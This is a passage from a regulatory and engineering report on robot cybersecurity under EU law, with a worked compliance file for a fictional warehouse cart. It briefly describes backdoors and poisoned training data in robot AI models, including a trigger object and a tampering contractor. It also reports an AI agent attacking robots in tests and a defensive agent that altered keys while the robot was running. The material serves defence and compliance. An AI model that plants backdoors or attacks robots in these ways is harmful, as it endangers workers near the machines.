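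For mobile robots, the main standards are ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, and R15.08, the US series on industrial mobile robots. Both began before work on EN 50742, so a cart maker has to assign the SRSLs itself. The designer of an arm mounted on a cart may have to combine requirements from the arm and vehicle standards. If the arm may move only while the cart is parked, the signal that indicates it is parked becomes part of the arm's safety function. The designer then has to protect that signal, and the software that produces it, at the SRSL the arm needs.

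## What the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act add

EN 50742 offers little protection against robot policies poisoned during training. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers that threat explicitly, but since July 2026 its security rules no longer apply directly to machines. The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products of all kinds, and part of it already applies to robots.

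### Poisoned data, poisoned models and deceptive inputs

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in a product that an outside body must assess. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are.

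The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. A random bit flip in a person detector's memory is one such fault. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that when no attacker is involved, robustness often concerns inputs that differ from the training data. For example, a detector trained in bright warehouses may fail in a dark one.

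For deliberate attacks, Article 15 lists several threats that are specific to AI:

| Threat | Example on a robot |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A contributor records wrong movements whenever a red mug is in view |
| Model poisoning | A downloaded base model already contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples | A printed patch hides a person from an unaltered detector |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone reconstructs images of workers from the weights |
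| Model flaws | An intruder learns that the detector misses crouching people |

Adversarial examples change nothing on the robot, so no signature or hash can detect them.

Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve these attacks. The article sets no detection rate, which is sensible while backdoor monitors are so unreliable. A provider can more easily show that it keeps signed training records and a clean earlier version of the model to retrain from.

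The wording of Article 15 of the AI Act does not clearly cover tampering by a contractor that a robot maker hires to fine-tune a policy. The article describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components, and its general rule covers "unauthorised third parties". The contractor has permission to change the weights, but the BadVLA attack assumes that it is the attacker. Article 15's list of threats is not exhaustive, so a careful provider should treat its own contractors as possible attackers.

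### How machinery left the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act's Annex I lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements directly. Only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products under Section B, mainly the definition of high-risk systems and the rules on testing in real conditions. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

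In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it writes under powers given by Parliament and the Council. The new rules must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and its other requirements for high-risk systems, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They have to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and can extend that period by two more.

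The amendment has no fallback if the Commission is late with the new requirements. Machinery stays in Section B whether or not those requirements exist, so Article 15 would not apply in the meantime.

It also has no transitional rule for robots already on sale. Under the AI Act, a provider may keep selling an unchanged model of a high-risk system if it lawfully sold the first unit before the rules took effect. Machinery would get a similar exception only if the Commission wrote one, so a manufacturer that plans to sell the same cart from 2027 to 2032 should not assume there will be one.

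### A person detector between January 2027 and August 2028

Suppose a manufacturer sells a connected warehouse cart with a built-in neural network that slows it near people. Its duties arrive in stages:

| From | Duties |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Meet the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on corruption and control systems |
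| 11 December 2027 | Meet the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Meet the new AI requirements, if the detector is high-risk |

Under the condition in the last row, the detector is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment. The detector is clearly a safety component. The July amendment excludes AI that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone, so a gripper policy that might drop a heavy load on a person can also be a safety component.

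The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation's notified-body categories, and therefore on the dispute about what "self-evolving" means. On the narrow reading, a cart with a built-in frozen detector needs no notified body, so the detector would not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it even after August 2028. It would be odd for rules on AI safety components to leave out such a common kind, so the Commission should settle the dispute before it writes them. Meanwhile, a manufacturer should keep the evidence that Article 15 would require, because it may be unable to collect records of training data years later.

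Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers of high-risk systems may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk AI in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. This presumption is of little use at first, because the Commission has not yet added those requirements.

The standards are late too. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, but as of early December 2026 it is not known to have been listed in the Official Journal. ETSI, another European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI as EN 304 223. They are useful as a checklist, but following them creates no presumption of conformity. Existing machine standards will not replace the missing ones either. In April 2026 the European Commission was reviewing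 about 670 of them and planned to restrict their listings where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. For now, the cart's manufacturer has to justify its own solution in the technical file.

### Would there have been a double assessment?

Legislators argue that applying both laws to the same machine could create overlaps, and that machinery needs rules suited to its sector. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the intended benefit is to spare manufacturers from assessing an AI component under the AI Act and then assessing the complete machine again. According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, ten countries, including Germany and France, had asked the EU to clarify the overlap.

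For altered weights, the AI Act overlaps with the Machinery Regulation, which already requires protection against corruption. Article 15 of the AI Act would have required the manufacturer to justify the same signature check under a second law.

But "double assessment" exaggerates the problem. For products in Section A, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and that single assessment covers the AI requirements too. The AI Act also lets companies combine their risk and quality management for both laws. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, pointed to these mechanisms during the negotiations and asked for evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

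A stronger argument for moving machinery to Section B is that it removes an obstacle caused by missing AI standards. Under Section A, a manufacturer that wants to avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards must follow those for AI as well as those for its product. If no AI standards are available, it loses that option even when the product standards are complete.

The machine builders' association VDMA supported the move but warned during the negotiations that the confusion caused by a halfway solution might outweigh its benefits. That warning still applies, because manufacturers are now designing robots for 2028 without knowing the requirements.

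### Are workers' safeguards in limbo?

Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific duties, and that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

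A forklift sold after January 2027 would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation. Its control system must not cause a hazard through an error in its logic, so a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a brake that regularly ignores people. Several of the AI Act's other safeguards have only partial equivalents:

| Subject | Machinery Regulation before the new AI requirements |
|---|---|
| Weights altered after signing | Covered by the rules on corruption |
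| Poisoned training data | No explicit rule, but the resulting errors must not create a hazard |
| Deceptive inputs | Covered if the attack is reasonably foreseeable and could cause danger |
| Accuracy | Described in the technical file where appropriate, with no explicit duty to tell users a figure |
| Record of safety decisions | Kept for one year, but only for self-evolving systems |
| Monitoring and incident reports after sale | No rule specific to AI |

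The unions are therefore right about the missing record if the forklift's network is frozen. They are also right that poisoned training data gets little direct attention. But they overstate the legal gap, because an injured worker's lawyer or an inspector could still rely on binding safety requirements.

The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay applies to all such products, including lifts, which remain in Section A, so workers would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed there.

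The sections differ more after August 2028, when a lift maker will have to meet Article 15 as written and a robot maker will have to meet whatever the Commission has written by then. industriAll Europe also points out that legislators cut the machinery categories with mandatory outside assessment from 25 to six during the 2023 negotiations. Since a system is high-risk only if its product needs such assessment, a short list could leave many detectors outside the new rules, however well the Commission writes them. Ståhl and Romani ask the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish a clear timetable with milestones, which would also help manufacturers.

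### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of a robot

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that have a data connection to a device or network, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. That includes practically every modern robot, as well as safety PLCs and laser scanners sold separately. Its main requirements apply to products sold from 11 December 2027. A product sold earlier, such as a robot sold in March 2027, has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date.

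The Cyber Resilience Act's integrity requirement is broader than the Machinery Regulation's. A manufacturer must protect programs, configuration and other data against changes that the user has not authorised, whether or not those changes could hurt anyone. An unauthorised halving of the gain on ABB's arm would probably fall under the requirement even if it only spoiled welds. The requirement also covers model weights, whether they are classed as software or data.

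The requirement concerns changes that the *user* has not authorised, so it does not require manufacturers to lock owners out. A robot that accepts its owner's signing key could comply, as long as its safety controller stays protected.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act as mostly a set of processes. Depending on the risk assessment, the manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay, publish information about fixed flaws and distribute updates securely. Unitree's update packages, which anyone could alter and repack, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to distribute updates securely.

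The manufacturer must also keep a list of the software components in its product. When Sigstore's maintainers fixed their signature library in November 2026, a manufacturer with such a list could have found the affected robot models in minutes.

Manufacturers must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product longer. Five years would be hard to justify for a robot arm that usually works for 20 years. Updates should install automatically where suitable, but users must be able to postpone them, for example until a robot has put down its load.

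### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before then. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains the deadlines. If a manufacturer learns at 9:00 on Monday that intruders are exploiting a flaw in its carts, it must send a first warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

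The manufacturer reports through one online platform, which passes the information to ENISA and the relevant national response teams. Markovic (2026) reported in September, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, that the platform was running.

The vulnerability report is required only for flaws that malicious actors are known to have exploited. Laflamme's demonstrations on two G1 humanoids would not have triggered it on their own, but an attack like TRITON would. The theft of a signing key would probably count as a severe incident even before anyone used the key.

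The duty to report an attack applies only once the manufacturer knows about it, so a robot that keeps no record of failed logins or rejected updates may be under attack for months without anyone having to report it.

### One set of evidence for several laws

For high-risk AI in Section A, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. A declaration based only on signed updates would not cover poisoned training data, which the provider would still have to address. Accuracy and robustness always need separate evidence.

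This shortcut is of little use to a robot maker, because Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The July amendment does not require the Commission to include an equivalent in the Machinery Regulation. Adding one to the new rules would be sensible, provided that it did not let manufacturers skip their checks on training data.

A manufacturer can still do much of the compliance work just once. For example, a test in which the robot rejects an altered settings file is evidence under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. In a joint risk assessment, the manufacturer can ask two questions about each file: whether a bad change could injure someone, and whether it could harm the user in another way. A change to the customer's stored floor maps may matter only for the second question, while a change to the protective fields matters for both.

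The manufacturer then has to check each law's remaining requirements separately. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act does not by itself create a presumption that the robot's safety functions meet the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer whose robot passes its safety assessment may also have no plan for fixing flaws in the robot's eighth year. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act in July. Authorities and notified bodies will probably follow the guidance, although it is not binding.

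### Does a certificate go stale?

In *Certifying Ghosts*, published in July 2026, Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents undermine the Cyber Resilience Act. He writes that the act works only if finding flaws takes scarce human skill, manufacturers can know a product's exploitable flaws when they sell it, attacks are rare enough to notice, and fixes arrive before attackers strike. He thinks the act can adapt to a surge in newly found flaws by letting manufacturers set priorities. But a product that passed its assessment in January may be easy to break into in February because a better attack tool has appeared, and nothing triggers a new assessment because nobody has modified the product.

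His evidence on speed comes from 3,549 exploited vulnerabilities. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. He acknowledges that most of the fall came before capable AI agents, and that the data leave out the more than 98% of vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. The figures are good evidence that slow updates are dangerous, but they do not measure how often robots are attacked.

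He also reports tests on two robots. An AI agent attacked each one without protection and then with the Robot Immune System, a defensive program that includes its own AI agent:

| Robot | Attack goals achieved without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 79% | 14% |
| Hookii robotic lawn mower | 75% | 8% |

With the defence running, no attack gained full privileges or control of safety-critical functions. The paper gives detection times of under 8 seconds for the humanoid and under 12 seconds for the mower, but calls them illustrative. Its account of the two tests omits the number of attempts, so the percentages are hard to judge.

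Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the result. Kaspersky identifies him as the founder and chief technology officer of Alias Robotics, which sells the Robot Immune System. The European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of about €2.5 million to the product's development. An independent team should repeat the tests before a regulator relies on them.

The choice of robots is a bigger problem for the argument. The G1 used the same secret keys on every unit, and the mower had a debugging service that required no login. A manufacturer that knew of such flaws could hardly claim to meet the Cyber Resilience Act. The tests may show that the defence helps a badly secured robot, but they do not show that a well-secured robot soon becomes unsafe.

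Mayoral-Vilches's general point is still sound. Under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer assesses the product as sold and does not have to reassess it when attack tools improve. The duty to keep testing and fixing products partly makes up for this. He would add periodic reassessment against current attack tools, which a manufacturer could start voluntarily, for example by having an AI agent attack a spare robot every month.

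Running a defensive agent on every robot is harder to justify, because the agent gives attackers another program to target. In tests, it also replaced keys and closed services while the robot was running. The Machinery Regulation requires a record of such interventions when they affect safety software, and forbids uncontrolled changes that could cause danger. The agent should therefore have no write access to the safety controller. This separation also helps with ordinary updates, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw in the main computer within days if the fix leaves the safety functions unchanged and does not require retesting them all.

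## A worked technical file for a warehouse robot

The W2 is a fictional warehouse cart with a camera at head height. Its manufacturer, also fictional, wants to sell it in the EU from March 2027. The W2's figures are invented unless a source is named.

The cart weighs 300 kg with its load and drives at up to 1.5 m/s. A laser scanner near the floor monitors the path ahead. When anything enters the scanner's protective field, the safety controller cuts the power to the motors and springs clamp the brakes. The main computer plans the route, exchanges data with the fleet server and runs a learned person detector.

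In the first version, the detector is only an aid. It makes the cart slow down early and steer round people, so that the scanner seldom has to trigger a hard stop and the load doesn't slide. The manufacturer checks this classification by removing the detector from the risk assessment. The remaining risks are still acceptable because the scanner and safety controller stop the cart without it. If the manufacturer had used the detector to justify a higher speed or a shorter scanner field, it would be a safety function.

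### The harm from a shortened field

The file starts with an ordinary risk assessment. Intertek (2026) traces many gaps in the safety cases of automated carts to manufacturers who rely on the cart standard, ISO 3691-4, and do too little of the general risk assessment in ISO 12100. For example, slopes and slippery floors lengthen the stopping distance and can raise the performance level that a braking function needs.

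On a level floor, the W2 travels 0.45 m during its 0.3-second reaction time and another 0.75 m while braking at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 1.2 m to stop. On a ramp that falls 3 cm per metre, gravity cuts the braking to about 1.2 m/s² and the cart needs nearly 1.4 m. The manufacturer therefore sets the full-speed field to 1.5 m.

Suppose someone shortens this field to 0.5 m and a person is standing in the cart's path on a level floor. For a field of length L, a speed v, a reaction time t and braking a, the cart hits the person at

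impact speed = √(v² − 2a(L − vt))

The cart travels 0.45 m before the brakes engage, which leaves 5 cm of the field for braking. It hits the person at √(2.25 − 0.15), or about 1.45 m/s, with 93% of its original kinetic energy. With a field of 1.0 m, the impact speed would be about 0.77 m/s. Neither change would be obvious to somebody who steps in front of the parked cart and sees the scanner react.

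### Critical files and possible attackers

The manufacturer lists the safety controller's firmware, its speed limits and the scanner's field table as critical. The main computer's firmware is not critical for the protective stop, but only because the safety controller uses its own wheel sensors to choose the scanner field for each speed. If it relied on the speed reported by the main computer, an intruder on that computer could report a low speed and make the scanner use the short field while the cart was moving at full speed.

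A corrupted main computer could still drive the cart off a loading dock, whose edge the scanner cannot detect. In the manual, the manufacturer therefore restricts the cart to halls without open edges. The manufacturer also records why the detector's weights are not critical in this version.

The most likely way to alter the critical files is through the service port, which is behind a locked panel. A technician could connect an infected laptop, as in the TRITON case, or restore an old backup by mistake. Someone on the warehouse Wi-Fi might take over the main computer, but it has no write connection to the scanner or safety controller. The threat list also includes a stolen signing key and poisoned training data.

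### Security levels and measures

The emergency stop button cuts power to the motors without software or an external interface, so it gets SRSL0. The protective stop and the speed limit get SRSL2 because a collision could cause permanent injury and the attack potential is moderate. It is moderate because an attacker needs access to the port or an infected laptop, and a technician has to turn a key switch before the controller accepts changes.

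The SRSL2 grade is debatable because AI agents may have made it easier to infect a technician's laptop. Moving to SRSL3 would change little for the safety controller, which already checks signatures at every start-up. The move would matter for the scanner, a bought-in part that protects its stored settings only with a checksum.

| Item | Threat | SRSL | Measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
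| Safety controller's firmware | A forged or outdated update through the service port | SRSL2 | Signature check at installation and start-up; minimum security number; key switch | Someone steals the signing key |
| Scanner fields | An infected laptop or an old backup shortens a field | SRSL2 | Integrator's signature; key switch; approved checksum in the safety controller; test at the charger | Someone alters only one side of a field and forges the checksum |
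| Detector's weights, as an aid | A false model arrives over the network | None, because the detector has no safety function | Signed model folder; minimum release number | A backdoor causes more hard stops |

The test at the charger needs no cryptography. A post stands 1.4 m in front of the docked cart. Before each departure, the safety controller selects the full-speed field and checks that the scanner detects the post. If someone has shortened the field to 1.0 m, the scanner misses the post and the controller keeps the motors off, even if the checksum is correct. The test cannot detect a field that is only 5 cm too short.

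### Evidence from component makers

The W2's manufacturer buys its motor drives, so part of the evidence has to come from the drive maker. Documentation from the German company SEW-EURODRIVE is a real example of what a drive maker provides. According to its *First CE declarations according to cybersecurity requirements*, the company signed its first declarations under the Machinery Regulation more than half a year before the deadline.

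Some SEW-EURODRIVE drives carry out safety functions in software, which the machine builder has to protect. Others have only safe torque off (STO), which stops the drive from powering the motor, and implement it in circuits without software. The company's *Protection of the STO control* explains that an attacker cannot compromise this function by manipulating the drive's software or data, but that the builder must still protect whatever controls it. The second kind suits the W2 because the drive's firmware cannot prevent the protective stop and the manufacturer has one less critical file to protect.

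SEW-EURODRIVE also compares its drives with each component requirement of IEC 62443. According to its *Structure of the tables*, each row shows whether the drive meets the requirement, meets it only with the right settings, or does not meet it, and whether the builder should add something. According to one row in *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR7)*, the products have no IT security settings. The additions recommended in SEW-EURODRIVE's *Cybersecurity for generation B inverters* include passwords on the computers engineers use to configure the machine.

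Other component makers should copy this format, because it lets a robot maker see at once what is left to do. But SEW-EURODRIVE's *How to use this documentation* bases its measures on security level 1, which covers only casual or accidental violations. The manual does not guarantee that a system will reach that level, and it does not address higher levels. Approach B in the draft EN 50742 requires level 2 for most of its categories, so a robot maker that chooses it needs more evidence than this manual provides.

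### Tests that try to break the rules

The manufacturer tests each measure by attempting what it should prevent:

| Action | Expected safe response | Record kept |
|---|---|---|
| Load safety firmware without a valid signature | The controller rejects it and keeps the installed version | Digest of the rejected file; controller's error message |
| Load last year's correctly signed firmware | The controller rejects it because its security number is too low | Security number of the file and the stored minimum |
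| Shorten the full-speed field to 0.5 m with the scanner's password but no signature | The safety controller finds an unapproved checksum and keeps the motors off | Old and new checksums |
| Shorten the field and adjust the file to keep the old checksum | The scanner misses the post and the motors stay off | Scanner's output at the charger |
| Try to send a field table from the main computer | The scanner receives nothing and its fields stay the same | Recording of the scanner's network traffic |
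| Cut the power while the scanner is saving a field table | After the restart, the cart uses a complete approved table or stays stopped | Checksum before and after |
| Raise the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 in the signed folder | The main computer does not load the detector, and the cart drives slowly using the scanner | Failed digest; measured speed |

Whenever the manufacturer tests that the cart rejects an invalid file, it also loads a valid one and checks that the cart accepts it. Otherwise, a cart would pass even if its update program was broken and rejected everything. The test cart should come from the production line, because a development cart may accept files signed with a test key. Each test record includes the tester's name, the cart's serial number and the digests of the installed files.

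A changed field also needs a physical test. According to a scanner manual from the German company SICK, reposted on ManualsHive, the technician compares the checksums on the PC and the scanner, transfers the configuration and confirms a verification report in the PC software. This procedure catches mistakes, but an infected PC could show a false report. The W2's technician therefore places a test rod just inside the field's far edge and each side, and checks each time that the safety controller orders a stop.

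The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that users be able to test safety functions, where applicable, and that they receive any special equipment and instructions they need to do so. The W2 therefore comes with the rod and a one-page test procedure.

### Risks that remain

The manufacturer explains why it accepts each remaining risk and when it will review the decision. These risks often come from flaws in bought-in parts. For example, SICK's *SCA-2026-0003* (2026) lists a network vulnerability in all firmware versions of several microScan3 and nanoScan3 safety scanners, and gives a mitigation as the remedy.

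If the W2 used one of these models, the manufacturer could argue that the flaw is hard to exploit because the scanner's network connects only to the safety controller. That argument depends on the fifth test in the table, so the file should cite that test's result. The file should also give a date for checking whether SICK has released a fix. From December 2027, the manufacturer will need this reasoning for the Cyber Resilience Act too.

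Some risks depend on what the owner does. CENELEC's draft requires the manual to describe the security the manufacturer expects from the surroundings and which modifications the manufacturer permits or prohibits. The W2's manual tells owners to keep the panel key away from the cart and not to connect the scanner to the warehouse network.

### An entry in the intervention log

In June 2027, an integrator lengthens the full-speed field because a customer's hall has a steeper ramp. The safety controller writes this entry:

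```
Entry:            412
Time:             2027-06-14 09:32:07 UTC
Start-up count:   338
Cart:             W2-00173
Change:           scanner field table
Old version:      full-speed field 1.50 m, digest 7c1e...90ab
New version:      full-speed field 1.70 m, digest e204...5d17
Credential:       card 22, integrator
Key switch:       on
Acceptance test:  passed, report 118
Previous entry:   digest 51f9...c3e8
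Authentication:   a87b...0e42
```

The draft EN 50742 requires only the type of change and a way to order the entries. The start-up count orders them even if the clock is wrong. The manufacturer adds the credential and the digests so that an investigator can identify the card and the exact files. The draft also gives an easily overlooked example, plugging in or removing a memory card that stores configuration data.

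Only the safety controller can write to the log, so an intruder on the main computer cannot add false entries. A security chip computes an authentication code over each whole entry, including the digest of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 412, its code no longer matches, and neither does the digest stored in entry 413.

An intruder who takes over the safety controller could use the chip to generate new codes and rewrite the whole log. The cart therefore sends each entry to the fleet server immediately. If the intruder gets in at 9:00, the server already has every earlier entry. If the cart sent its log only at midnight, the intruder could rewrite nine hours of entries, and the server would have no earlier copy to compare them with. Nothing protects the entries written after 9:00, which the intruder can invent or suppress.

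The server should accept new entries but provide no way to edit old ones. Siemens drives similarly send security events to central storage using Syslog, a common logging protocol. Someone who controls the server may still be able to alter the records, so the trade magazine instrumentation.co.za overstates the protection when it calls the result tamper-proof. The W2's owner can reduce this risk by having the manufacturer also keep a copy of the latest digest. According to IBF Solutions, the draft EN 50742 lists Syslog among its example formats.

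### When the detector becomes a safety function

A year later, customers want to use the W2 beside low conveyors, where workers lean into the aisle. The conveyor hides their legs from the scanner, and their heads and arms are above the scanner's beam. The cart now depends on the detector to stop for them, so it can injure someone the detector misses.

The manufacturer moves the detector from the main computer to its own small computer, with a separate camera, error-correcting memory and a direct connection to the safety controller. Leaving the detector on the main computer would make the operating system, the camera software and any program that could disturb the detector critical too.

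New weights arrive through the fleet server, which is connected to the internet, so the attack potential is significant and the new function needs SRSL3. The detector's computer must have secure boot and check the weights cryptographically at start-up and while the cart is working. If the check fails, the cart can no longer fall back on the scanner and has to stop.

The manufacturer also has to show that the unaltered detector works. IEC TR 62998-2, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, contains a worked example of a safety sensor system on a mail-carrying robot. The example's headings include limits of use, the kinds of object the system must detect, sensing zones and dependability under environmental influences. For the W2, the manufacturer would describe the people the detector must detect, including people standing, leaning and crouching in light and dark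 clothing, and state the permitted range of lighting.

To support a claim that the detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the detector misses a fraction p of people, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. A hundred images of the same person walking past count as one encounter. Even 30,000 encounters may not include a backdoor's trigger, so the file also needs the signed records of the training data and the base model.

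When the detector was only an aid, the W2's manufacturer assessed the cart without a notified body. The detector now has a safety function, so whether a notified body is required depends on whether "self-evolving" covers a model with frozen weights. The manufacturer chooses to involve one because a later ruling that one was required could interrupt sales.

In Intertek's *Cyber Meets Safety* (2025), the engineer Paul Yu lists four kinds of record that he expects notified bodies to request:

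| Expected record | What the W2's manufacturer can show |
|---|---|
| Digital change management | Release records, signatures and the intervention log |
| Risk assessments for AI components | Limits of use, miss rates and training records |
| Hardening of access paths and interfaces | Locked panel, key switch and the results of the tampering tests |
| Verification and security of software that controls hydraulics or pneumatics | A statement that the cart has neither |

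This is one engineer's forecast, and a notified body may ask for more. But the manufacturer needs nearly all of these records for its own risk assessment anyway.

### Following a model update

Release 17 of the detector sometimes misses people who crouch beside pallets, so the manufacturer trains release 18 on more examples of crouching people. The manufacturer then converts the new weights for the cart's chip and tests the converted file.

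On 2,000 deliberately difficult scenes, release 17 misses 12 people and the first version of release 18 misses 8. But 5 of those 8 are standing on ladders, compared with one of the 12 that release 17 misses. Although the new version misses fewer people overall, it is less safe for workers on ladders, so the manufacturer rejects it and retrains the detector.

The next version does not have this weakness, but it takes 0.1 seconds longer to process an image. At 1.5 m/s, this lengthens the stopping distance from 1.2 m to 1.35 m. Yu asks how manufacturers should handle the safety categorisation when a model update affects braking distance or response time. One answer is to treat the response time as part of the assessed design. The W2's manufacturer could keep the 1.2 m stopping distance by lowering the top speed to about 1.39 m/s, but it would have to change and retest a safety setting. Instead,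 it makes the network smaller, which brings the response time back to 0.3 seconds.

Before release, the manufacturer runs the final version through the whole test set and then checks that a real cart stops for a dummy leaning over a conveyor. It does not repeat the scanner and emergency stop tests, because the update changes neither. It signs the model folder again, including the new release number and the record that links the deployed file to its tests. The firmware keeps its old signature. Once release 18 has worked reliably, the carts raise their minimum release number so that nobody can reinstall release 17.

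### ARC-2 and changes approved in advance

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, suggest a general way to decide when a changed robot needs a new assessment. They treat the certified state as a region B that contains every acceptable state, and measure how far the robot's present state S(t) is from it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region. For models that change often, one proposal is to approve a range of changes in advance, similar to the change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration uses. The W2's range could require that the camera stay the same, that the response time be at most 0.3 seconds, and that the detector miss no group of people more often than before. The final version of release 18 is inside this range, and both rejected versions are outside it.

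The proposal also covers changes in the robot's surroundings. If a warehouse dims its lights to save electricity, the weights still have a valid signature, but the old test results no longer apply. Eide and Holt would have the manufacturer either recertify the robot for the new conditions or revise the conditions in which it may work.

When a confirmed failure leads to recertification, the new tests must include that failure. For example, if the W2 had missed people crouching beside pallets, the tests would have to include them. A suspended robot would return to work in stages, starting with one in which a person confirms every consequential action. For an ordinary update, the W2's manufacturer can use a simpler version of this staged return by running the new detector beside the old one for a week without letting the new one control the cart.

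Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on real or simulated data, and they give no thresholds for particular robots. It is also unclear how to combine a delay of 0.1 seconds and four missed people into one distance. Their proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Continuous monitoring also produces about 150 million entries in five years for a single value recorded every second, so the W2 stores such readings separately from its intervention log.

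A range approved in advance has limited legal effect in the EU. A planned update is not a substantial modification, but a notified body that has certified the design must still approve every change that may affect compliance. The manufacturer and the body could agree beforehand on the tests for routine releases to speed up each approval.

| Change to the W2 | What the manufacturer or integrator retests | What they sign again | Does the notified body have to approve it? |
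|---|---|---|---|
| New detector weights with the same response time | Full detector test set and one stop with a dummy | Model folder | Yes |
| New weights that respond 0.1 seconds later | The same, plus stopping distance and speed limit | Model folder and safety settings | Yes |
| New camera | Everything that depends on the detector | Model folder, and firmware if it changes | Yes |
| Longer scanner field within the permitted range | Field edges with the test rod | Field table | No |
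| New route planner on the main computer | That the main computer still cannot reach the scanner or safety controller | Main computer's firmware | No |

The last column assumes that the notified body certified the design of the detector system, not the manufacturer's quality system.

The manufacturer also has to go back to the notified body even if the cart has not changed. A design certificate lasts at most five years, so one issued on 1 March 2028 expires by 1 March 2033, and the manufacturer has to apply for renewal 6 to 12 months before it expires. The body must also follow changes in the state of the art and tell the manufacturer if they require further investigation. The manufacturer must request a review when such a change affects the certified design. These duties partly answer Mayoral-Vilches's objection that better attack tools do not trigger a new assessment, but only for products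 with such a certificate. The manufacturer assessed the first version of the W2 itself, so no outside body has these duties for that version.
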